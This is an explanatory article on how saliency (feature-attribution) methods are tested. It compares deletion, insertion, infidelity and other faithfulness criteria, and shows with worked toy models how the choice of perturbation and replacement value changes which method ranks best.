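# Testing saliency methods consistently: the choice of perturbation and the difference between image and text data

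## What saliency methods are and how they are tested

A saliency method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to one of the model's outputs. Many papers call this feature attribution. The parts, or features, may be pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence or columns in a table. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, which software usually draws as a heat map over the picture or as coloured words in the text. Developers use the maps to find out why a model went wrong, and clinicians and scientists use them to decide whether to trust the model. But two methods can give quite different maps for the same model and input. Researchers have devised dozens of tests to find out which maps to trust, and the tests often disagree as well.

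In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. It labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, and the saliency map for that prediction marked the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, first without saliency maps and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

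Saliency methods can score the words in a sentence in the same way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) examines a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. For "how many townships have a population above 50?" the model predicted that the answer would be a number, and the words "how many" scored high, as one would hope. For a question about whether Charles Oakley had played more minutes than Robert Parish, the model correctly predicted a yes-or-no answer, but the word "charles" scored as a reason for that prediction.

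### The main families

The simplest methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of one class's score with respect to each pixel of an image and ranked the pixels by its size. This takes a single backward pass through the network. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first approximation to how the output would change if the input were zero.

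Both methods go wrong where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, although nothing but x could have raised the output. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline: an input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It collects the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input x, and the score of feature i is

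(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 gives x the full score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers by which the model represents the word) with zeros.

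*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a method of the same name for convolutional image networks. The method works on the network's last convolutional layer rather than on the pixels. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values. The resulting grid is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in some well-known networks, but it distinguishes between classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers only the cat.

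The last family of methods perturbs the input and records the model's output. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, hides random sets of words or image patches, then fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. Variants closer to the original count more in the fit, and the fitted weights are the scores. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. In practice it estimates this average because there are too many orders to try them all. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) dims an image with many random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel stays visible. In a photograph of sheep where a model had also detected a cow, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

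Most of these methods need a way to replace or remove a feature. Gradient times input and RISE use zero, integrated gradients uses the baseline, LIME greys out a patch or drops a word, and SHAP averages over other possible values. A test that removes features also depends on how they are removed, and a method that removes them the same way may have an advantage.

### Why there is no answer key

To mark a saliency map right or wrong, a tester would need to know the true importance of every feature to the model, and nobody knows this for an ordinary trained network. Petsiuk and colleagues object to using human judgement instead, such as boxes that people have drawn around the object in each picture. If a model recognised a car partly by the road, a map that marks the road is correct, but the box counts it as a mistake. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine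 your CAM*, imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them will learn the cross, and a doctor will reject a map that correctly shows this. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth, the features responsible for the label in the data and the features that influence the model's prediction. Most tests of saliency methods are meant to measure how well a map identifies the second kind.

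Researchers can establish which features a saliency method should highlight by controlling the data or the model. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted six kinds of geometric shape onto busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and gave every class the same mix of backgrounds, so that only the shape could reveal the class. Their models reached about 99% accuracy, and they treated the shape's pixels as the correct explanation. That is reasonable, though a model may need only a corner to tell a square from a circle. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that could use at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words. Neither approach is available when the model already exists and the data come from a source such as a hospital.

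The remaining way to test a map is by experiment, changing something and observing the result. In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, the tester removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is good, confidence drops sharply early on, so the area under the confidence curve is small. Their insertion test adds pixels back instead.

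A drop in confidence doesn't prove that the damaged pixels mattered, because the damaged picture may be so unlike the training data that the model's output means little. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that separated the effects of damaged data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving method. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that a method can be proved to have, such as giving a non-zero score to any feature that makes a difference on its own. Such proofs rule out some bad methods, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

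*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found the same difficulty nine years later, running a deletion test on a breast MRI classifier with four ways of removing a patch. When patches were filled with an extremely dark value, a map of random numbers scored 0.355 and the real methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, where lower is better, so the test barely separated saliency methods from noise. When patches were instead blocked inside the model's attention computation, the random map scored 0.512 and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, scored 0.336. Those two also swapped ranks from one filling to another, but the margins were well inside the confidence intervals, so the gap to the random map is the firmer finding.

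### Saliency Cards

Someone choosing a saliency method therefore has to compare papers whose tests differ in ways that are easy to miss. To organize this literature, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 papers that introduce saliency methods and 33 evaluations of such methods in *Saliency Cards*. From the properties that recurred, they derived ten attributes in three groups. A saliency card is a short standard document that describes one method by these ten attributes.

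| Group | Attribute | What the card records |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Whether the same model, input and label always give the same map |
| | Hyperparameter dependence | How far the map depends on settings that the user must choose |
| | Model agnosticism | How much access to the model's internals the method needs |
| | Computational efficiency | How much computing one map takes |
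| | Semantic directness | How simple it is to say what a score means |
| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Whether the map reflects the model's response to changes in the input |
| | Label sensitivity | Whether the map changes with the output in question |
| | Model sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the model changes in a way that matters |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | Whether the map leaves out unnecessary features |
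| | Perceptual correspondence | Whether what a person sees in the map matches the scores |

The methodology entries mostly describe how a method works. Test results go under sensitivity and perceptibility, and input sensitivity alone has fifteen tests. To compare results, Boggust and colleagues labelled each one pass, fail or inconclusive, which they admit is partly a matter of opinion. If a paper reports only that one method beat another, it is unclear whether one, both or neither passed.

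They then interviewed nine people for 30 to 60 minutes each: three machine-learning researchers, three developers of saliency methods, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. Their answers about which attributes mattered for their own work conflicted. The biologist wanted minimal maps because colleagues had to read them over long chains of amino acids. One developer wanted the opposite, fearing that a minimal map would hide a spurious cue. A researcher who routinely alters image backgrounds needed input sensitivity, while a developer who works only with data like the training data did not care about it. The interviews show that such conflicts exist, but a sample of nine, four of them from the team's professional network, is weak evidence of how common they are. The study also did not measure whether people who use the cards end up with better maps.

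The reactions to the tests matter most for anyone who has to compare results. Seeing the evaluations side by side surprised the participants, because tests of one attribute could differ so much. Boggust and colleagues name two differences, in a single sentence, and cite one work for each side:

- for meaningful perturbations, which should alter the model's output, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018);
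- for noisy perturbations, which should leave the output as it was, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, a paper that appeared again as a book chapter in 2019;
- for images, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for Saliency Map Evaluation of Deep Learning Explanation Methods*;
- for natural language, Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*.

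Boggust and colleagues define input sensitivity to cover both meaningful and noisy changes to the input. If a change affects the model's output, the changed features should get importance, and if it does not, they should get no extra importance. A method can meet one requirement and fail the other, so results from input sensitivity tests can't be compared unless we know which requirement was tested.

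The comparison between images and language is harder to interpret. The Saliency Cards table lists the image paper and the language paper together under only one attribute, perceptual correspondence, and their tests of it measure different things. The image test checks whether a pixel's brightness on the screen is proportional to its score, while the language test checks whether the marked words agree with what people consider important. If the two tests give different results for a method, the cause may be the kind of data or the property measured.

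### What is at stake

Eight of the nine people interviewed had used saliency methods, and all eight had chosen theirs because it was popular in earlier work. Two also mentioned that it was easy to implement. They were often unsure whether the method suited their task, and they found it tedious to search the papers for the answer. One interviewee, a researcher, checks models for fairness by inverting a sensitive attribute such as race and seeing whether the decision changes. A method without input sensitivity could give that attribute a low score even when the model discriminates based on it.

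The radiologist raised the X-ray case, worried that a software vendor might leave an important setting at an unsuitable default. In an X-ray, black pixels carry meaning and may indicate a fracture. Integrated gradients with the usual black baseline treats those pixels as unimportant, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula above is zero where the pixel and the baseline are both black. The score is then zero however the model uses the pixel. Boggust and colleagues present this as a danger and report no patient harmed by it. The same default can also spoil a deletion test. If the test removes pixels by turning them black, a black fracture stays as it was, the model's confidence does not change, and the test wrongly confirms that the fracture is unimportant.

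Somebody who has to run such a test, or judge a published one, faces these decisions in roughly this order, since each one narrows the next:

1. What is the claim? "The map marks the pixels this fracture detector relies on" and "a radiologist can read the map at a glance" concern different attributes and need different tests.
2. Which change bears on the claim: one that should alter the model's output, or one that should leave it alone?
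3. How does the change carry over to the data at hand? Black is a poor filling for an X-ray, and a sentence has no black at all.
4. How do the recorded outputs become a score and a ranking? In the MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole deletion curve, while Gradient Attention Rollout came out slightly ahead on the first 30% of it.
5. Does the test work? At the least, a map of random numbers should do clearly worse than a good one.
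6. What would a stranger need to know to repeat it? The filling, the size of the patches, the order of removal and the class whose confidence was recorded all belong in the protocol.

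## Deciding what the test is meant to show

Boggust and colleagues list fifteen tests under input sensitivity, and a tester has to know which of them bear on the claim being checked. The tests' names don't reliably show this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, use "faithfulness" for a test that removes features and records the model's output. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, use the same word for a test that swaps words and compares the two saliency maps. The "sensitivity" test of Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measures how much a map changes when the input barely changes. A low value is good on that test, although input sensitivity is desirable on a saliency card.

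It is more useful to sort the fifteen by what the tester changes and what the tester then records.

| Kind of test | What the tester changes | What the tester records | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | The input, while the map stays fixed | The model's output | Completeness, deletion, faithfulness, infidelity, insertion, LeRF, MoRF, region perturbation |
| Map test | The input | The saliency map | Input consistency, input invariance, robustness, sensitivity, stability |
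| Retraining test | The training data, and with them the model | The new model's performance | ROAR, sufficiency |

Most output tests use only the order of the scores. MoRF (most relevant first) and region perturbation remove the highest-scored features first, as deletion does. Insertion starts with a blurred image and restores features in the same order. LeRF (least relevant first) removes the lowest-scored features first, so the output should hardly change in the early steps.

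Three output tests use the scores themselves. For faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola correlate the scores with the drops in the model's probability when they remove features. For infidelity, Yeh and colleagues make many random changes to the input and use the map to predict how much each will change the model's output. The prediction is the sum, over all features, of the feature's score times the amount it changed. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions. Completeness checks that the scores add up to the difference in output between the input and a baseline, as those of integrated gradients always do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with completeness built in pass this test trivially. Any map with the right total also passes, even if it ranks the features wrongly.

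To test a saliency map, the tester changes the input, computes a second map and compares it with the first. Tests of robustness, sensitivity and stability make small changes, such as adding slight noise. Tests of input consistency replace nouns in a sentence. To test input invariance, Kindermans and colleagues shift every input by the same amount and also alter the model to cancel the shift.

Yeh and colleagues point out that a method that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect score on sensitivity, a map test, but would give the user no information. A method that does well on a map test therefore also needs to do well on an output test. The two need not conflict. When Yeh and colleagues smoothed maps moderately, by averaging the maps of nearby inputs, both infidelity and sensitivity improved in most cases.

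Boggust and colleagues describe both retraining tests as checks on whether the highly scored features are enough to train a new model that performs as well as the original. But the new model may learn from features that the original ignored. If two columns of a table carry the same information and the original used only one, a model trained without that column will do just as well with the other. The result then reflects what information the data contain rather than which features the original model relied on.

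### What makes a change meaningful or noisy

Whether a change is meaningful or noisy depends on how the model responds, not on how the change looks. Boggust and colleagues give an adversarial attack as an example of a meaningful change. Such an attack is designed to make the model give a wrong answer, and the alteration may be too slight for a person to see. Kindermans and colleagues shifted every pixel in a set of handwritten digits from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 0. This changed all the numbers, but the altered model gave the same output for each image as before, so the change counts as noisy.

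In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) turn this definition into a rule for testing saliency maps. They transform an image and check whether the model still assigns it to the same class. If it does, the maps for the original and transformed images should be alike, and if it does not, they should differ. The same transformation can therefore be noise for one model and a meaningful change for another.

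An output test measures the model's response to a perturbation, whereas a map test assumes a particular response, which the tester has to check by recording the output for both inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recorded it when they added noise to an image of a digit. The model's probability moved by at most 0.0001, while the maps from several methods changed considerably. Without the probability measurement, nobody could tell whether the methods or the model had been unstable.

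A tester also has to decide what counts as an unchanged output. If the probability of a class falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the predicted class stays the same, so under the rule in *COSE* the map should stay the same too. In a deletion test, the same fall would be strong evidence that the removed pixels mattered.

A model can give the same output for different reasons. For example, a model that computes 3a + 2b returns 7 for both (1, 2) and (3, −1), but a contributes 3 to the total in the first case and 9 in the second. A map of contributions should change between these inputs, but a tester who looked only at the output would count that change as a fault. Ding and Koehn therefore set a stricter condition, that the perturbation must not change how the model decides. They concede that this "decision mechanism" has no standard definition and that there is no practical way to compare two of them,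 so they rely on the design of their sentences. "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because" should both lead the model to expect "she" on the same grounds. That is plausible, but it remains an assumption about the model. The input invariance test doesn't need this assumption, because the model is altered to cancel the input shift at the first layer and everything after that is identical.

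### One model, two maps

In the same small model, the choice of test decides the outcome. Let f = 3a + 2b, with a = 1 and b = 2, so the output is 7. The output rises by 3 for each unit of a and by 2 for each unit of b, so the gradient map is (3, 2), which ranks a first. Gradient times input multiplies these numbers by the feature values and gives (3, 4), which ranks b first.

The test then sets each method's top feature to zero. Removing a lowers the output from 7 to 4, a drop of 3, and removing b lowers it to 3, a drop of 4. Gradient times input ranks b highest, so it does better on this test.

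Suppose instead that the tester replaces a feature with its average in the data, and that the averages are 0 for a and 1.8 for b. Removing a still lowers the output by 3. Removing b only changes it from 2 to 1.8, which lowers the output by 0.4. The gradient now scores better on the test, although neither the model nor the maps have changed.

Next, a noisy change adds 1 to a and subtracts 1 from b in every input. This raises 3a + 2b by 3 − 2 = 1, so we subtract 1 from the model to compensate. The input is now (2, 1), the model is 3a + 2b − 1, and the output is still 7. The output for every other input is also unchanged. The gradient map stays at (3, 2), but gradient times input becomes (6, 2) and now ranks a first. Its ranking has reversed even though the model behaves the same. Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on their digits, where the gradient passed and gradient times input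 failed.

Other tests also separate the two maps. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that changing a higher-scored feature should move the output more than changing a lower-scored one by the same amount. A change of one unit moves the output by 3 for a and by 2 for b, so the gradient passes and gradient times input fails. Completeness with a zero baseline requires the scores to add up to 7, so gradient times input passes and the gradient fails. The result for infidelity depends on how the tester uses the scores. If the random changes set either a or b to zero and the tester multiplies each score by the size of the change, as the definition requires, the gradient predicts both drops exactly, while gradient times input predicts a drop of 4 × 2 = 8 for b, where the true drop is 4. If the tester instead reads each score directly as the predicted drop, gradient times input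 is exact and the gradient is out by 2 on b.

| Test | Gradient (3, 2) | Gradient times input (3, 4) | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top feature, zero as replacement | drop of 3 | drop of 4 | Gradient times input |
| Remove the top feature, average as replacement | drop of 3 | drop of 0.4 | Gradient |
| Change the top feature by one unit | change of 3 | change of 2 | Gradient |
| Completeness, where the total should be 7 | 5 | 7 | Gradient times input |
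| Infidelity, scores read as rates (lower is better) | 0 | 8 | Gradient |
| Infidelity, scores read as drops (lower is better) | 2 | 0 | Gradient times input |
| Map after the shift, where the ranking should stay | (3, 2) | (6, 2) | Gradient |

The gradient correctly gives a rate, and gradient times input correctly gives a contribution measured from zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call these local and global attribution. Their example is a model of the capital that two investments will produce in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Someone with a little money to invest would want to know the rates, 1.05 and 10. But for an investor who put 100 into the first and 5 into the second, the contributions are 105 and 50, so most of the capital came from the investment with the lower rate.

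Yeh and colleagues conclude that testers should compare local and global maps separately. They prove that the choice of perturbation determines which map scores best on infidelity. If the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best map is the gradient. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the best map multiplied by the input gives the drop in the model's output from removing each feature. If the tester sets groups of features to zero with a particular weighting, the same product gives the Shapley values behind SHAP. A published ranking by infidelity therefore means little unless the paper describes the perturbations.

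### Three parts of every output test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a general account of such conflicts. They describe a criterion as a choice of three things:

- a set of comparisons, which are altered versions of the input, chosen by a stated rule;
- a rule for judging each comparison from the model's output on the original and on the altered input;
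- a way to combine the judgements, usually by taking the average.

Infidelity changes the input at random, measures the squared error of the map's prediction for each change, and averages the errors. Region perturbation removes more and more of the top-ranked squares, measures the drop in output for each version, and averages the drops. Describing both tests in the same three steps lets us compare them step by step. Shanklin and colleagues accept such a rewriting only if it ranks every pair of explanations exactly as the original criterion does.

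They rewrite eight criteria and sort them into three groups. The *correspondence* group requires the scores to predict or track changes in output. It includes infidelity and faithfulness correlation, in which the tester replaces random sets of features and correlates the drops with the summed scores. The *dependence* group requires the output to change when the tester disturbs the top-ranked features. It includes comprehensiveness, region perturbation and the prediction gap on important features, which adds noise to those features. The *retained support and invariance* group requires the output to stay high when the tester keeps the top-ranked features, or to stay the same when the tester disturbs the others. It includes sufficiency, insertion and the prediction gap on unimportant features.

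Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from DeYoung and colleagues, who devised them in 2020 for text. Both begin with a selected set of words R, which may be the highest-scored words on a map. Write s(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class. Then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because the prediction weakens without the marked words, and low sufficiency is good because those words support the prediction by themselves. (*Saliency Cards* uses "sufficiency" for a different test, from Carter and colleagues.) Suppose a model rates a film review as positive if it contains "wonderful" or "moving", and the review contains both. A map that marks only "wonderful" is perfect by sufficiency, since that word alone produces the model's full score. Its comprehensiveness is zero, since "moving" keeps the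 model's score unchanged after the tester deletes "wonderful".

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a pair of maps in opposite orders. They build a model with four features, each either present or absent, where absent features take the value zero. The output is 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first, second, third or fourth feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They then compare three maps, using the two highest-scored features of each as the set R.

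| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map is the best on one criterion. The first matches the drop in output when each feature is removed alone, so its infidelity is zero. But the features work in combination, since the output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 present and 6 with only features 3 and 4. Removing features one at a time does not reveal this. The model is also well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with real networks and maps.

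### Why the criteria disagree

According to the work on measurement that Shanklin and colleagues draw on, two tests of the same property can disagree for three reasons. People may have conflicting ideas of the property, as they do of fairness and privacy. They may share an idea whose details have to be settled for each use. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but measure it with error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that disputes over faithfulness mostly arise for the second reason.

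Their main evidence comes from rewriting the eight criteria. All eight judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so they share a standard. Each rewritten criterion also gives the same rankings as its original, so the criteria differ in the quantity they define, not in how well it is computed. A further argument doesn't depend on these criteria. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate, but a saliency map doesn't come with one. Someone has to choose whether to read the map as predicting how much the output will change, ordering the features, or picking out a set of them, and whether that set is what the prediction needs or what is enough for it.

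The further argument is the stronger of the two, and the two-feature model supports it, since (3, 2) and (3, 4) are both accurate once the user says whether the numbers are rates or contributions. The evidence from the rewriting is weaker than it looks, because Shanklin and colleagues admit a criterion to their scheme only if it judges by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. Every criterion in the scheme therefore has to do so. Some researchers have a rival idea of faithfulness, that an explanation must follow the model's internal computation, and a test built on that idea could not have entered the comparison. Shanklin and colleagues mention this idea themselves and limit their conclusion to the kinds of test they cover.

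*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten faithfulness metrics into one form, among them deletion, insertion, infidelity and region perturbation, and proves that a single map can be the best on all ten. The proof assumes that a map exists whose summed scores agree with the drops in output for every possible set of removed features. In the four-feature model no such map exists. To agree with the drops from removing features one at a time, the scores must fall from feature 1 to feature 4, so features 1 and 2 together must outscore 3 and 4 together. But removing 3 and 4 lowers the output by 19, while removing 1 and 2 lowers it by only 14. The theorem holds for models whose features act separately, such as 3a + 2b with a fixed replacement, so it doesn't contradict Shanklin and colleagues' reversals, which need features that interact.

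Guo and colleagues also changed one of the tests, infidelity, to make it fit. Their version measures correlation, where Yeh and colleagues used squared error. Multiplying every score in a map by ten would not change its result under the new version, but the map would score much worse under the old one. The network that they trained to produce maps got the best overall result on the ten metrics, across 12 tasks with images, text and tables. However, they had selected its training examples by those ten metrics and trained it directly on one of the correlations, so the result shows that a method can be tuned to many tests at once, not that the tests measure the same thing.

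Seven of the fifteen tests in *Saliency Cards* fall outside the scheme. Shanklin and colleagues explicitly exclude ROAR because it retrains the model, and Carter's sufficiency test, as Boggust and colleagues describe it, does the same. The other five are map tests, which need a second map, while the scheme judges one explanation by the model's outputs. Shanklin and colleagues' argument may still extend to map tests. The word "faithful" also leaves open whether it is enough for the class to stay the same, as in *COSE*, or whether the model must also decide in the same way, as for Ding and Koehn.

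### A refused loan

The setting where people use an explanation can determine some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues work through a case from US law, where a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but it does not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons.

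Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, averaging over all possible orders of the factors as SHAP does. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to a test with the same three parts as the others. The comparisons replace groups of factors with reference values, and the best notice is the one whose named factors correlate most closely with the drops in score.

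The reference should be an applicant who only just qualified, because a notice explains why the lender refused one applicant when it approved others. An example in the official interpretation uses this kind of reference, taking averages among applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Under the law, the notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, which supports the same choice. The Wells Fargo method allows this reference, but the researchers' own illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

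It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. The method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or enquiries would. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

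DeYoung and colleagues' two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, also disagree when the notice above is compared with one that names late payments and credit use. Changing the named factors from the applicant's values to the reference values lowers the score by 5.5 for the first notice and by 7 for the second, so the second is better by comprehensiveness. Keeping the applicant's values for only the named factors leaves 5.5 of the original 9.5 points for the first notice and 3 for the second, so the first is better by sufficiency. An applicant who wants to know what to fix should prefer comprehensiveness, but a regulator who wants to know whether the stated reasons are enough by themselves to produce the refusal might prefer sufficiency.

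Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule to replace the method. They point out that considering each factor separately also fails. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, and neither factor gets any credit. They leave open the treatment of joint effects, the rule for judging, and the way of combining. So even in a field with detailed regulations, the setting determined only one of several choices. A tester of image classifiers, with no regulator to consult, will have to justify more of them.

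### Which disagreements are still measurement error

Tests can conflict even when they are testing the same claim. Shanklin and colleagues reserve the term measurement error for cases where two procedures are meant to measure the same quantity and one or both measure it inaccurately. Better measurement should then bring the results closer together.

Infidelity is an average over random changes, so with few samples, two runs of the same test may rank two methods differently. Stability depends on the worst case near an input, which the tester can only search for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 40 evaluations per search for LIME, which is slow, and 200 for the other existing methods. A shorter search tends to find a milder worst case, so their figures probably understate LIME's instability. They still found that small changes affected explanations from LIME and SHAP most, and the shorter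 search cannot explain that finding for LIME.

Replacement values can fall on either side, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. It helps to state what the altered input stands for. In the MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, a very dark patch and a patch blocked inside the model's attention were both meant to represent the model not having that part of the picture. With the dark filling, the test could barely distinguish real maps from random numbers, so that filling suited the purpose poorly. The two references for a loan represent different people, one who only just qualified and one with an excellent record. Comparing against each answers a different question, so extra sampling will not make the results agree.

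The two-feature model illustrates both situations. If a and b are sums of money, zero means having none and the average represents a typical client, so a tester could reasonably compare against either. After the shift, zero no longer means anything. Setting a to zero now causes a drop of 6 instead of 3, and setting b to zero causes a drop of 2 instead of 4, although the model treats every case as before. Both methods now rank a first and tie. Replacing the features with their averages still causes drops of 3 and 0.4, because the averages shift with the data, to 1 and 0.8. A verdict that depends on an arbitrary choice of encoding is an error, whatever claim is being tested.

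The four-feature model has no error to remove, because every number is exact, the tester samples nothing, and all sixteen combinations of features are legitimate inputs. Tests on it can disagree only because they check different claims. Comparisons on real networks mix error with differences between claims, and a published ranking rarely lets a reader separate them. A tester can separate them by fixing the claim first, then repeating each test with more samples, another random seed and another replacement that stands for the same thing. If the results still change between repeats, they are too uncertain to rank the methods. If each test gives steady results but the tests still disagree, the tester has to decide which test fits the claim.

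## Removing features: what to put in their place

To check whether a saliency map marks the features a model relies on, testers usually remove the marked features and run the model again. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so removed pixels must be replaced, and the model responds to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original pixels. In the two-feature model above, changing the replacement from zero to an average reversed the result. In photographs, a replacement can also make the image unlike anything in the training data, or leave enough information for the model to predict the answer.

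### The removal procedure

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, worked out the removal test for colour photographs and called it region perturbation. The tester goes through five steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for the class the model predicts, and rank the regions of the image by their scores.
2. Replace all the pixels in the top-ranked region.
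3. Run the model on the altered image and record its score for the same class.
4. Move to the next region, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and repeat.
5. Average the curves over many images, and compare them with curves for regions taken in random order.

Samek and colleagues used squares of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image, and gave every pixel in a square a random colour. They replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of it, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. Their summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve, averaged over all images:

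AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here f is the model's score for the class, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3, the drops from the original score are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the AOPC is their average, 0.3. Because the most relevant regions are replaced first (MoRF), a larger AOPC is better.

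Samek and colleagues compared methods on 5,040 images from each of three data sets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best. Several members of the team had helped to devise it. Gradient maps gave mixed results for a classifier trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes. On test images from MIT Places, they at first did clearly better than random order, but on scenes from another collection, SUN397, they did worse than random order. Samek and colleagues suspect that the SUN397 images differ too much from the training data for the gradient to be informative.

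The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues follows the same steps but continues until no original pixel is left. In 2018, their own method, RISE, did better than the others on both this test and their insertion test, using ImageNet photographs. With a ResNet-50 network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. On insertion, where higher is better, RISE scored 0.727, LIME 0.694 and Grad-CAM 0.677.

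The deletion and insertion tests do not always agree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that, for its own saliency method on 1,000 ImageNet images, sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. It recommends deletion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far from it. The recommendation favors a method that scores best on deletion, but the argument applies to any method, at least for the early steps. Late in deletion, nearly all of the image has been removed too, and the area under the curve includes those steps.

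### Tests that use the size of the scores

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* estimates faithfulness by removing one feature at a time, restoring it before removing the next, and correlating the drops in probability with the scores. Suppose that removing each of three patches lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and that their scores are 6, 2 and 1. The scores are proportional to the drops, so the correlation is 1. Scores of 60, 20 and 10 would give the same correlation.

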